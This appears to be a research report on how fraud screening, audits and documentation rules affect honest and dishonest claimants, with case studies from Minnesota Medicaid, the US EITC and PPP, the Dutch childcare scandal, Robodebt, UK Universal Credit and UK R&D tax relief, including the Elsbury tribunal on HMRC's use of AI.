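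In October 2025 the state announced prepayment review, in which the contractor Optum would check claims from the 14 services before the state paid them. Optum's *Minnesota Payment Integrity* (2026) calls the process "AI-enabled", but it consisted largely of 192 tests based on the state's policy manual. An AI tool helped turn the manual into database queries, which analysts reviewed. The published evidence is therefore mostly about rule-based screening and does not show how well a machine-learning model would choose claims.

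On 30 December, Minnesota suspended all payments for 14 Medicaid services, although providers had understood that it would hold only suspicious claims, according to Minnesota Reformer's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (2026). One St. Paul company with 45 clients could no longer guarantee its carers' wages, and some carers stopped coming to work. The owner tried to look after clients himself. Another provider took out a second mortgage to pay staff.

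In the first round of the review, the state rejected about 20 claims out of the roughly 80,000 it reviews each round, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Optum begins Minnesota Medicaid audit*. More rejections may have followed, since the state can take up to 90 days to review a complicated claim. Optum's first report flagged items worth about $231,000, not counting those the state was already going to refuse. A single care agency in Brainerd was waiting for more than $200,000. The second report, in January, flagged items worth $2.7 million, over 80% of it for autism services.

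The state described the interruption as a one-time delay, but providers now wait longer to be paid for each claim. Connolly (2026), the state's Medicaid director, explained the new timetable to legislators in *House Human Services Committee Hearing*. Optum takes about five days to check the claims, and the state takes another five to review the flagged ones. Providers still receive a payment every two weeks, but it now covers claims from one cycle earlier.

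In another invented example, a company bills $100,000 every two weeks and spends $95,000 of it on wages and other costs. It misses one payment in January and never catches up while it stays in business, because every later payment also comes two weeks late. It has to find $95,000 from savings or a loan, which equals its profit for 38 weeks. A blanket delay can therefore do more harm to honest providers than to dishonest ones that provide no care and so have few wages to pay. The state could have avoided most of this harm by advancing one cycle's typical billing to established providers, or by continuing to pay unflagged claims on the old schedule.

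It is still uncertain whether the review drove many legitimate providers out of business. Heartland Community & Home Care announced in January that it would close after 40 years, and blamed "ongoing disruptions in state funding", according to Alpha News. Other organisations told Disability Scoop that the delays had forced some legitimate businesses to close (*State Cuts Off Thousands Of Medicaid Providers*, 2026). These accounts are credible, but they come from the affected industry and do not show how many closures the review caused. Some of the companies may already have been close to failure. Any closure was probably harder on clients than usual, because the state was also barring new providers from the 14 services.

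The benefits are uncertain too. Optum credits the wider project with more than $165 million in avoided costs, because questionable billing fell between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Optum did not deliver its first prepayment results until 31 December, so held claims cannot explain the fall. The October announcement may have deterred some fraudsters, or honest companies may have billed less. Alpha News reported that in a separate test on four years of old claims, Optum's rules flagged over 90% of those for autism services. The state said that a flag did not necessarily mean a claim was inappropriate. With so many claims flagged, staff would have little help deciding which to review first.

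### When the state cannot finish its own checks

Minnesota cut off many more providers in May 2026 through a separate check called revalidation, which relied on documents and unannounced visits instead of automated claim reviews. The federal government had set a four-month deadline for work that normally takes three to five years. It also paused $549.7 million in Medicaid funding to the state between February and July, according to KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026).

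By the 31 May deadline, staff had made 2,300 visits to about 5,500 providers. The state stopped payments to more than 3,000 of them, according to KAXE's *MN resumes payments to most Medicaid providers cut off in anti-fraud effort* (2026). Some had not sent the required documents. Others had sent everything and were waiting for an answer, including a group home whose application had been with the state since March. These latter cases resemble procedural denials, except that the agency had missed a step rather than the provider.

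Within two weeks, after protests from legislators and disability advocates, the state resumed payments to 2,140 providers while it dealt with their appeals. It could have let them keep billing from the start, just as HMRC now keeps paying Child Benefit while it waits for a family's reply. Many of the checks were still unfinished, so the reinstatements do not prove that all these providers were honest. In October federal officials said that nearly one in three high-risk providers could not offer services, and called this evidence of widespread fraud. The state replied in its *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (Minnesota Department of Human Services, 2026) that failing to complete revalidation does not establish fraud.

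## Why honest people stop claiming after audits and accusations

A check can keep honest people away from public support long after the agency has closed the case. Some went through the check themselves, such as a mother who lost her tax refund last year and does not dare claim this year. Others only heard about one from a sister or a newspaper. The rules are the same, but these people now expect a wrongful flag to be more likely or more harmful, so a benefit that was worth claiming may no longer seem worth the risk.

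Good causal evidence exists only for people who were themselves checked. An agency knows whom it checked, and if it chose some of them almost at random, researchers can compare their later claims with those of similar people it did not check. Nobody keeps a list of people who only heard about a check, and after a national scandal there are few unaffected people to compare them with. Evidence on people who only heard about checks comes mostly from surveys, which measure fear better than they measure what people did about it.

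### Audits by post

The strongest study concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the wage subsidy that low-income Americans claim on their tax returns. By official estimates, between 23% and 32% of the money claimed each year from 2006 to 2022 was claimed wrongly, and at least 43% of claimants asked for too much. Many of these wrong claims may be honest mistakes. The official guide to the credit is 38 pages long, and whether a parent can claim a child depends partly on where the child lived during the year.

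*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) followed people for up to seven years after the IRS audited their Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claims by post. IRS computers compare returns with other records and with the taxpayer's past filings. About 78% of returns claiming the credit raise no concern. The others receive a risk score, which is an important factor in choosing whom to audit. The IRS keeps the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the score comes from fixed rules or machine learning.

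Audited people are riskier on average, so comparing them with all other claimants would be misleading. But the IRS may audit one return and not another with a similar score and the same apparent problems, partly because the number of returns it receives varies during the filing season. Guyton and colleagues kept only groups of similar returns in which the IRS had audited some and not others. They then weighted the returns to make the audited and unaudited ones comparable. If the IRS had audited a quarter of a group, for example, each audited return would count four times and each unaudited return one and a third times, which gives the two sets equal total weight.

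The sample includes about 510,000 audited returns and 981,000 unaudited ones from 2008 to 2015. It excludes married couples filing jointly and the riskiest returns, which the IRS nearly always audits. The remaining returns still have risk scores in the top 6% of all EITC claims. The results therefore describe people whom a risk score would plausibly select, and may not apply to a typical claimant.

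The IRS begins an audit by sending a letter that gives the taxpayer 30 days to provide proof, such as a birth certificate or school records. It holds the refund in the meantime. If the taxpayer does not reply, the IRS sends more notices and refuses the credit after about six months. Anyone it refuses must add an extra form to their next claim, and some tax software could not file that form electronically. The IRS can also ban people from the credit for two years if it decides they were reckless, or for ten if it decides they broke the rules deliberately.

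More than 90% of the audited people lost the whole credit, and over half lost it because they did not reply or never received the letter. A year later, about 65% of the unaudited group claimed the credit. The audits reduced claiming by about 30 percentage points, or nearly half. The share filing any tax return fell by 22 points among the self-employed and 15 points among wage earners.

These people had average incomes of about $14,000 and $17,000. Over seven years, their refunds fell by a total of about $5,200 per self-employed person and $7,000 per wage earner. After four years, the gap in claiming had shrunk to between 10 and 13 points because more of the unaudited group had stopped claiming, not because audited people had resumed. The unaudited group's children may have grown too old to qualify.

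### How much of the fall was false claims ending

The table splits the first-year fall by audit outcome. The last column is each group's share of audits multiplied by the fall within that group. The ranges cover the self-employed and wage earners.

| How the audit ended | Share of audits | Fall in claiming a year later (percentage points) | Contribution to the overall fall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
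| Letter undelivered | 11% | 28–31 | 3 |
| No reply | 42–43% | 31–35 | 13–15 |
| Credit refused after a reply, without the taxpayer's agreement | 22–24% | 29–31 | 6–7 |
| Credit refused with the taxpayer's agreement | 14–16% | 33–40 | 5–6 |
| Credit allowed in full | 8–9% | 7–9 | less than 1 |

People who agreed they should not have received the credit account for 5 or 6 of the 30 points. Most of that is probably audits ending false or mistaken claims, as they are meant to. People who proved their claims account for less than one point. The other 22 to 26 points come from people whose eligibility nobody established.

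Some of those people were surely ineligible. Everyone in the wage-earner sample had reported wages, but only 45% had an employer's wage report on file. After the audits, the share reporting wages on a tax return fell by 14 percentage points, while the share with an employer's report fell by only about 2. The largest drop was in reported wages of $10,000 to $20,000, roughly the range that brings the biggest credit. We would expect this if some people had invented wages and then stopped, but an honest worker's wages also disappear from tax returns when she stops filing.

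A year after an audit, the chance that someone else claimed a child from the audited return was 7 to 8 percentage points higher. If we count a credit as still claimed when another person claims it for the same child, the fall shrinks from about 30 points to 19 or 20. The new claimant may have been the right person all along, such as a grandmother the child lived with. Or the family may have moved a false claim to someone the IRS had not audited. The share of children whom nobody claimed rose by 10 to 13 points. Some of their families may have given up money they were entitled to, although others would not have qualified.

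Audits also seem to have driven away honest people. Filing fell no matter how much tax employers had withheld. Low earners usually have to file a return to get that tax back, so some probably gave up money they were owed whether or not they qualified for the credit. Claiming also fell less among the people the IRS was most likely to audit. If the IRS's scores were accurate, the audits discouraged less suspicious claimants more than the most suspicious ones.

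If an audit alone discourages eligible people from claiming, the effect should appear among those who proved their claims. Their claiming fell by 7 to 9 percentage points in the main sample, and Guyton and colleagues suggest that being audited may have discouraged them. But in a larger, less closely matched sample, claiming fell by only 2 points among self-employed people who won their audits and rose by 5 points among wage earners who won. People who win an audit may also be more organised than other eligible people. It is therefore unclear whether an audit discourages honest people who win it, but losing the money appears to have a much larger effect.

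The behavior of people whose letters came back undelivered supports this. They cut their claims about as much as people who received the letters, although nobody had taught them the rules or made them deal with an auditor. But they lost their refunds, which could have led eligible people among them to conclude that they did not qualify.

The study cannot show how many eligible families stopped claiming. If eligible people in the groups with unknown eligibility left at the same rate as the others, every 100 audits drove away two to three eligible claimants for each 10% of those groups who were eligible. Nobody knows whether that share was 10% or 50%. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's experiment with frozen refunds showed that some people who stay silent are honest, but it covered identity checks on a different group, so it cannot be used to estimate the eligible share here.

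These findings should apply best to other systems that use a risk score to select people, freeze their money and demand documents by post. They are a poor guide to checks that staff resolve in a day without stopping a payment.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents an advance towards their childcare costs, based on the income and childcare hours they expect. It settles the amount after the year ends, and parents who received too much must repay the difference. The government became much stricter from 2012, after cases of organised abuse. Kok, Heil and colleagues (2022) write in *Evaluatie toeslagenstelsel*, an evaluation for the finance ministry, that people later judged this policy too harsh for the mistakes involved.

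The tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose some applications for checks, but much of the harm came from what officials did next. They could reclaim a whole year's allowance from a parent who could not prove she had paid a small part of the costs herself. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. *Ouders vrezen voor kinderopvangtoeslag* (2025), a press release from the parents' group Stem van Ouders, reports that it badly hurt more than 43,500 parents.

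Some of the victims stopped claiming other support as well. *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag* (van der Grient and Kay, 2021) reports a survey commissioned by the organisation responsible for compensating the victims. The survey took a random sample of 10,000 of the roughly 40,000 parents who had registered as possible victims, and 1,085 answered. They said the authority had demanded about €27,000 from them on average, and 64% had little or no trust in the government. The researchers also recorded comments that people no longer dared to apply for allowances.

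The survey does not give the share of parents who felt this way. It probably missed some of the most frightened parents, because the compensation organisation's own staff made the telephone calls, and parents who avoid the government may not want to answer its survey. Other parents had stopped working or studying because their children could no longer go to childcare, so they had lost a reason to claim the allowance as well as the confidence to do so.

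The fear also spread to people nobody had accused. *Youth-Centered Intervention to Lower the Threshold to Municipal Support*, a case report on young people from affected families, describes how some of them stayed out of sight of services that could help because they were ashamed. When one tried to explain what had happened, other people did not believe the government would treat a family that way. These interviews help explain why someone might avoid support, but they are too few to show how common this is.

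### Fear of repayment and actual take-up

In October 2025, Stem van Ouders polled 6,790 parents, and 65% said the childcare allowance caused them stress or fear. 58% said the scandal was an important reason. The group wants the government to replace the allowance, and parents with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond, so these percentages may be too high for parents in general.

Fear does not always stop people from claiming. Vroonhof, Fris and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Monitor niet-gebruik toeslagen* that only 3.4% of eligible parents, or about 13,900, went without the childcare allowance in 2021. The rates were 11.8% for the healthcare allowance, 11.0% for the rent allowance and 8.0% for the child budget, which is extra support for lower-income families. They attribute the difference to the large sums the childcare allowance pays. In the parents' poll, 80% called childcare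 their household's biggest expense, and many people will claim despite their fear if the alternative is giving up their job.

The 3.4% probably also misses some of the people whom the scandal scared away. It covers only parents who used registered childcare, because the others did not qualify. A mother who was afraid to claim the allowance and left her children with their grandparents instead does not count as an eligible non-claimant. The figure comes from a sample survey for a single year, so it cannot show whether non-use changed after the scandal. Non-use was higher among parents with low incomes and less education, who might be more afraid of a large debt or find the application harder.

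Figures for the other allowances do not show a general withdrawal from the system. Kok and colleagues report that non-use of the healthcare allowance was stable from 2015 to 2020. In a study for the government's economic research bureau, Verberk, Hofland and Presse (2025) found that non-use of the child budget fell between 2018 and 2021, when the scandal became widely known, even though non-use rose elsewhere in the system. Incomes and the rules were also changing, which could have hidden a small effect.

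Recipients' opinion of the benefits agency also held up fairly well. According to Panteia's *Hoe burgers toeslagen ervaren* (2026), a study for the finance ministry, their rating of its performance was slightly lower from 2021 to 2023, but in 2024 it reached its highest level since the survey began in 2010. This is encouraging, though the survey leaves out people who stopped claiming because they were afraid.

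Some people claim the money but cannot fully use it. Panteia found recipients who did not dare to spend their allowances in case they had to repay them. The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, has planned a "cautious advance" that would let people choose to receive less each month than they are entitled to (*Stand van de Uitvoering 2025*, 2025). This may be a sensible way to avoid debt, but it leaves the household with less money for bills. People who leave the money in the bank and people who take a smaller advance both count as successes in take-up statistics.

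### What keeps non-claimants away

Dutch officials accept that fear keeps some eligible people from applying for allowances. In a letter, the finance ministry's directorate for allowances, Directie Strategie, Recht & Beleid Toeslagen (2025), listed distrust of the government and worry about large repayments among the reasons people do not apply. It also said that some people do not bother because they are entitled to very little. The letter gives no estimate of how many people have each reason, but more than €1 billion in allowances went unclaimed in 2021, so even a modest share due to fear would be a lot of money.

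*Psychological barriers to take-up of healthcare and child support benefits* (2023) tested several possible explanations for take-up together in a representative sample of 905 Dutch people. Whether people thought they were eligible explained take-up best. For the healthcare allowance, people who feared having to repay were less likely to think they were eligible. Fear may therefore work indirectly, by making someone with an uncertain income assume that she does not qualify. The study did not find this link for child support, and the analysis was exploratory. The link could also run the other way, because people who already doubt that they are eligible have good reason to fear repayment.

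People who have had bad experiences tend to be more afraid, but this link is also hard to interpret. Kok and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 recipients, and the 9% who had had a negative experience with allowances were more afraid of repayment and found the system more of a hassle. People under financial stress also had worse experiences, and they might have been more afraid of debt anyway.

People also fear repayment for reasons other than fraud screening. In 2020, 1.4 million of the 6.3 million households that received Dutch allowances had to pay some money back, and about 130,000 of them struggled to do so. Most had received an advance that turned out to be too high, and a more accurate fraud model would not help them. The government plans to replace the childcare allowance in 2029 with a payment made directly to childcare providers, so parents would have nothing to repay. The payment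 would cover 96% of the cost, up to a maximum hourly rate, for all working parents.

Kok and colleagues found that the stricter policy's checks and fines had made recipients slightly more likely to think that the authority would catch fraud. They consider it possible that fraud fell as a result, but they did not measure the effect. None of this evidence shows how many honest or dishonest people stopped claiming because of the scandal.

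### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used data matching and a fixed rule, not machine learning. The government proposed it as a budget measure in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from current and former welfare recipients. The system compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no better information, it spread the annual figure evenly across the year, much as Michigan's MiDAS system did with quarterly wages. People then had to prove they did not owe the money.

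Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The scheme was ruled unlawful in 2019. The official inquiry found that it "made many people feel like criminals", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry's first of 57 recommendations was that the benefits agency design its processes mainly around the people they are meant to serve (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

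Someone who receives a false debt for a benefit she claimed years ago has a reason not to claim again. But nobody seems to have measured how many eligible Australians did not claim because of Robodebt. Comparing the number of people on benefits before and after the scheme would not show this, because the pandemic caused a huge rise in claims only months after the government stopped using averaged income.

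The unfinished cases might offer a better comparison. In 2022 the government dropped investigations of almost 200,000 people, according to The New Daily. It had told about 124,000 that they were under review, but the other 73,000 never knew. Researchers could compare how often the two groups later claimed benefits. This would give a causal estimate only if the government had chosen whom to tell for reasons unrelated to their future need for support, and it would miss people who avoided benefits because of news coverage.

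### Reviews of Universal Credit claims

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now checking existing Universal Credit claims on a very large scale. It set up Targeted Case Review in 2022 to find and correct wrong claims, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Staff ask claimants for evidence such as bank statements and go through it with them. The published evidence therefore covers document reviews by staff, not the accuracy of a machine-learning model.

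In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) report the first empirical study of these reviews. They traced the scheme's rapid growth and the law behind it, and interviewed 22 claimants who had been reviewed. They conclude that the scheme raises significant questions about whether DWP can review millions of claimants fairly, especially since similar programmes in other countries have led to serious failures.

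Interviews like these can reveal a confusing request or an unreasonable deadline that DWP's statistics would not show. They cannot show what share of eligible people give up their claims afterwards, because 22 people are too few and the study has no comparison group of similar claimants who were not reviewed. They also leave out people who heard about the reviews and therefore never applied.

The reviews saved an estimated £581 million between 2022-23 and 2024-25, more than DWP had expected. Much of this may come from stopping payments that people should not have received, but spending also falls when an eligible person closes her claim because she cannot face sending in her bank statements. DWP would need to track what happens to people after their reviews to learn how many honest claimants stopped claiming.

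## How screening affects honest and dishonest firms

A firm that pays taxes usually has accounts, bank statements and someone who understands them, so it may find it easier than a household to meet a demand for proof. The strongest evidence that a check can deter fraud and still spare honest claimants comes from a paperwork rule for firms in an American relief programme, which involved no risk score or machine learning. Screening has gone much less smoothly in Britain's tax relief for research and in another American relief scheme, the Employee Retention Credit.

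### Proof for loans above $150,000

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) lent $814 billion to small American firms during the pandemic. Firms did not have to repay money they spent on wages and other permitted costs. Banks and other private lenders handled the applications for a fee, and the federal government guaranteed every loan. A lender that accepted a borrower's word in good faith risked nothing, so it had little reason to check applications closely. In the first phase, from April to August 2020, lenders largely relied on what borrowers told them.

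When the second phase began in January 2021, a firm that had already borrowed could borrow again only if its revenue had fallen by more than 25% between 2019 and 2020. Repeat borrowers asking for more than $150,000 had to prove this when they applied by sending a tax return, bank statements or quarterly accounts. Other repeat borrowers had to keep the documents in case the government asked for them later.

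Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023), in *Screen Now, Save Later?*, used the records of all 11.5 million loans to measure the rule's effect. Among firms that borrowed in both phases, they compared the change in irregular loans for firms whose first loan was more than $150,000 with the change for firms whose first loan was smaller. Wu and Meyer used the same method for Indiana's counties. The government announced the rule five months after the first phase ended, so no firm could have chosen the size of its first loan to avoid it.

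The researchers could not see fraud directly, so they looked for loans that broke the programme's limits. One sign was a loan too large for the number of employees the firm had reported. The first-phase maximum works out at about $30,000 per employee. Another sign was more than one loan to the same firm in a single phase.

The rule cut the chance of an oversized loan by 0.5 percentage points and of a duplicate loan by 0.2 points. These effects are large for such rare events, since only about 1% of first-phase loans were oversized. Overpayments fell by an average of $3,551 per borrower across 209,482 larger borrowers, or $744 million in total. Aman-Rana and colleagues estimate that the same rule would have saved $1.5 billion if it had applied from the start.

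Irregularities had followed similar trends in the two groups during the first phase, which supports the comparison. The researchers also repeated the comparison using only firms whose first loans were between $100,000 and $200,000, because firms in that range should be similar on either side of the threshold. The effects were in the same direction but smaller. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than the $744 million figure, which relies on comparing quite large firms with very small ones.

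### Why firms asked for $150,000

Many firms avoided the rule by asking for smaller loans. In the second phase, an unusually large number of loans were for exactly $150,000 or slightly less, a pattern economists call bunching. The first phase had no significant jump at that figure. Firms with an irregular loan in 2020 were much more likely to bunch than firms with a clean record.

Aman-Rana and colleagues use this difference to judge how much the paperwork burdened honest firms. In their model, an honest firm that borrows an amount *g* above the threshold gains

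*v*(*g*) − *ηg* − *φ*,

while a dishonest firm gains

*v*(*g*) − *ηg* − *φ* − (1 + *τ*)*π*(*g*).

Here *v*(*g*) is the value of the money to the firm, *η* is its reluctance to ask the government for support, and *φ* is the burden of the paperwork. A dishonest firm also expects a penalty *π*(*g*), which rises by the proportion *τ* once the firm has handed over a document that investigators could use against it. Below the threshold, *φ* and *τ* are zero.

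Suppose the paperwork costs an honest firm the equivalent of $1,000 (an invented figure). A firm entitled to $150,500 will request $150,000 to avoid the paperwork. A firm entitled to $170,000 will send the bank statements, because it would otherwise give up $20,000 that it need not repay. If the paperwork cost $20,000 instead, honest firms entitled to between $150,000 and about $170,000 would cut their requests to $150,000. The number of honest firms at the threshold is therefore a rough measure of the burden.

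A dishonest firm has the same paperwork to do as an honest one but also fears what the document might reveal, so it will give up more money to avoid sending it. If the paperwork were the main reason for bunching, both kinds of firm would bunch at similar rates. The large difference between them suggests that fear of being caught mattered more. The rule discouraged dishonest claims much more than honest ones.

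This comparison shows only that the burden was small relative to the deterrent; both could have been large. Two other findings suggest that the burden was also small in absolute terms. Firms with clean records borrowed almost the same amounts in both phases, and larger borrowers were no more likely than smaller ones to drop out of the programme.

### How far the result carries

The researchers' signs of fraud can be wrong about a particular firm. A lender may have miscounted an honest firm's employees or submitted its application twice, and a careful fraudster who invented a plausible payroll would look clean. These mistakes probably do not undermine the bunching result. Putting some honest firms in the suspect group and some dishonest ones in the clean group would make the groups look more alike, so the true difference is probably larger than the measured one.

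A more serious gap is that none of the measures shows whether a firm's revenue had fallen by 25%, which the document was supposed to prove. The study found that firms became less likely to break other rules when they had to prove they met this one. That is good evidence of deterrence, but it does not show how many ineligible firms the requirement kept out or how many eligible firms could not prove their losses.

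Some dishonest firms reduced their requests instead of dropping out. A firm that cut its request from $250,000 to $150,000 still received $150,000. The $744 million measures the reduction in overpayments, not the removal of fraudulent borrowers. It is less than 0.1% of the programme, but still a good return on asking for one document.

The honest firms in the study were also unusually well placed to comply. They had borrowed once already, so they had a lender and knew the process. Firms could borrow about $30,000 per employee, so only those with more than five employees qualified for a loan above the threshold, and the rule never applied to self-employed people working alone. The firms covered by the rule needed only records they already kept for tax purposes.

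The threshold also helped honest firms that had lost their records, because they could still ask for $150,000. In Indiana, by contrast, a household missing one document could lose its whole benefit. An agency that demands the same proof as the PPP but doesn't offer a smaller, simpler payment should expect to lose more honest claimants than the PPP did.

The result is a poor guide to machine-learning screens that keep their criteria secret. Firms responded to the PPP rule because they knew exactly when it applied and what they would have to show. A hidden model is harder for dishonest firms to plan around, but it also leaves honest firms unable to tell how to avoid a wrongful flag. An agency could combine the two approaches, for example by using bunching as one input to a risk score. Gingerich told UVA Today (*Pandemic Relief Efforts Help Prove Need for Stricter Applications*, 2023) that the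 bunched firms were a good place to start looking for fraud, but that bunching was not a "smoking gun" against any one of them.

### Britain's research tax relief

In Britain, firms that do research and development (R&D) can claim a reduction in their corporation tax or a cash payment. The relief costs about £8 billion a year and is meant to encourage more research. Until 2024, most small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) claimed through a separate, more generous scheme. HMRC has to decide whether a project seeks a real scientific or technological advance, and it can't determine that from bank statements.

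For years HMRC did not know how many of these claims were wrong. It then began inspecting a random sample of SME claims in detail, starting with those for 2020-21. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that about half of SME claims for 2021-22 were wrong at least in part, and that 30% involved no qualifying research. Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn in the R&D tax relief* (2024) points out that HMRC's published losses leave out all the years before it started measuring.

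Most of this was not fraud. Fewer than 10% of the sampled claims showed signs of it, and HMRC blames some of the rest on agents who persuade firms to claim. In one HMRC example, an agent tells a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000, pays the agent £1,600 and later has to return the full £4,000 with interest. The owner may have acted in good faith, but the restaurant was never entitled to the money. By contrast, a software firm that did real research but included the wrong salaries in its claim is an honest claimant that made a mistake.

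HMRC responded by increasing its R&D compliance staff from about 100 to more than 500. It checked 10% of claims in 2022-23 and 17% in 2023-24. The share rose mainly because claims fell from 90,000 to 61,000, while checks grew only from 8,300 to 9,700. Since August 2023 every firm has also had to file its claim online with a form describing the research. HMRC uses the form in a risk assessment that helps it choose which claims to check, but it does not say whether the assessment uses fixed rules, a risk score or machine learning.

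The table shows HMRC's latest estimates of error and fraud alongside the number of SME claims. The estimate for 2022-23 comes from NAO's *HMRC accounts 2024-25*, and those for later years come from HMRC's latest annual report (2026). The claim numbers are official statistics reproduced in Leyton's *An examination of 2025’s R&D Tax Credit Statistics*.

| Year | Error and fraud, as a share of the cost of all R&D reliefs | Claims under the SME scheme |
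| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019-20 | not measured | 74,190 |
| 2020-21 | 16.7% | 76,135 |
| 2021-22 | 17.6% | 71,805 |
| 2022-23 | 9.9% | 53,150 |
| 2023-24 | 6.4% | 36,885 |
| 2024-25 | 5.3% (projection) | scheme replaced |

Within the SME scheme, error and fraud fell from 25.8% of the cost in 2021-22 to 11.1% in 2023-24. If valid and incorrect claims had disappeared at the same rate, the percentage would not have changed, so HMRC's measures must have removed or corrected incorrect claims faster than they drove away valid ones. But the percentage does not show how many valid claims disappeared.

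### How many of the lost claims were valid

SME claims fell by about 34,900, or nearly half, between 2021-22 and 2023-24. Nobody has measured how many of the missing claims were legitimate, but HMRC's random sample allows a rough minimum estimate. If 30% of the 2021-22 claims, or about 21,500, involved no qualifying research, and all of those had disappeared by 2023-24, the other 13,400 missing claims would have come from firms with at least some qualifying research.

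This estimate assumes that the mix of claims would otherwise have stayed the same, and it does not show that the checks caused the loss. The government also changed the rates of relief, so some firms may have decided a smaller payment was not worth claiming. Others may have stopped doing research. The size of the fall seems to have surprised HMRC too. ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), a consultancy's review, notes that the authority cut its estimate of SME relief for 2023-24 by about £920 million after receiving fuller data, without explaining why.

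HMRC offers some evidence that the claims that disappeared were ineligible. The value of claims fell most in arts and entertainment and in hospitality, where HMRC expects little research. In the random sample, 91% of the money claimed by hotels and caterers was claimed incorrectly. First-time claims, 46% of which were worthless, also fell sharply. Jones (2025) reports in *R&D Tax Relief*, a note from an accountancy firm, that the number of new claimants fell by 59% in the latest year of statistics.

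HMRC also reports that the value of claims fell most among firms that spent less than £20,000 on research. This is less reassuring, because about half of these small claims in the random sample were fully correct, almost the same as for SME claims overall. They differ mainly in their value, with average relief of around £2,000, so a firm has little to gain by defending one.

Suppose answering an enquiry costs a firm £5,000 in fees and staff time (an invented figure). If the firm has a 17% chance of being checked, its expected cost is £850. That is over 40% of a £2,000 claim, not counting any fee for preparing the claim. A firm claiming £200,000 would hardly notice that cost. The Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body, warned in *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* that some firms were leaving the scheme because an enquiry cost more than the relief was worth.

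When half of all SME claims contain mistakes, even a mediocre screen will flag many claims that need correcting. In 2023-24, 77% of HMRC's checks led to an adjustment, so wrongful flags were not the main problem. If that rate applied to all 9,700 checks, about 2,200 found nothing to correct. Checks took an average of 246 days, a long time for a small company to wonder whether it will have to repay money it has already spent.

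The 77% may also be too high. BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims* objects that HMRC counts every correction as error or fraud, although many firms give up because they don't have time to defend a claim. If such cases are common, HMRC's estimates exaggerate both the original problem and the accuracy of its checks. BDO and other advisers earn money from these claims, so they have an interest in making this argument. HMRC could test it by reopening a random sample of abandoned claims and having specialists assess them at no cost to the firms.

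Another HMRC measure probably burdened honest firms much less. More than 90% of claims with signs of fraud named someone else's bank account for the payment, often an agent's. Since April 2024 HMRC has, with limited exceptions, paid the firm directly. An honest firm now has to pay its agent itself, which is a minor inconvenience compared with an eight-month enquiry.

HMRC has since changed how it handles enquiries. According to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026), the team that ran its campaigns among small businesses no longer opens new R&D cases. A more specialised team now handles them, and each case has a named owner. HMRC also planned a pilot for May 2026 that would let most SMEs ask, before claiming, whether a project counts as research. An early answer should help an honest firm far more than a fraudulent one, because the fraudulent firm would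 have to describe research it never did.

### The Elsbury decision

Some firms stopped trusting HMRC because they suspected that AI was writing its letters. Thomas Elsbury, who runs a business that advises on R&D claims, asked HMRC in December 2023 whether and how its R&D compliance team used large language models such as ChatGPT. HMRC twice replied that it held the information but would not release it. It later refused to confirm or deny that it held any, arguing that either answer could help fraudsters. The Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information in the UK, accepted this, and Elsbury appealed.

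Elsbury won in August 2025. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal held that HMRC could not credibly withdraw an admission it had made twice. It also found that HMRC had produced no evidence that answering yes or no would increase fraud. The tribunal ordered HMRC to state whether it held the information, and then either to supply it or to give proper grounds for refusing, so Elsbury was not guaranteed to learn anything about how HMRC used AI. The Commissioner did not appeal, according to RPC's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, and HMRC had until 18 September to comply.

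In the freedom of information case, the panel accepted that letters from HMRC showed signs of AI use and that this, together with more frequent enquiries, had made firms distrustful. It found that these factors risked discouraging legitimate claimants, especially small businesses, and so "undermining" the purpose of the relief. It also thought it plausible that claims had fallen as much because honest firms gave up as because fraudsters were deterred.

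The court's statement is striking, but it is weak evidence of how many firms gave up. It rests largely on what Elsbury told the panel, including that some small businesses had repaid relief worth £5,000 to £10,000 with interest because they could not face an enquiry. He has a commercial interest in the scheme, and the Commissioner sent nobody to the hearing to question him. The signs of AI he described included American spellings and long dashes, which people also use. He also said that some letters did not fit the facts of the claim. That is more worrying, but a hurried official using a template could equally have made the same mistake.

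HMRC eventually told Elsbury that its R&D team did not use generative AI to work on claims and had no approval to write letters with it, according to a Financial Times report cited in *HMRC's plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025). The newspaper also reported suggestions that individual caseworkers might have used such tools without permission. By March 2026 HMRC had given trained staff, including R&D caseworkers, access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It had also tested a tool that summarises R&D reports, but only on finished cases.

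The ruling has not made HMRC's methods public in general. In July 2026 the Commissioner decided in another case, ICO's *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (2026), that HMRC could withhold some information about R&D claims because releasing it could harm tax collection.

If HMRC's answer is accurate, firms were worried about a system that did not officially exist. The worry could still have put them off claiming, and for nearly two years HMRC refused to say that officials write their own letters, which might have reassured them. HMRC had good reason to keep the criteria for its checks secret, since a fraudster could use them to avoid detection, but knowing who writes the letters seems much less useful to a fraudster.

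### The Employee Retention Credit

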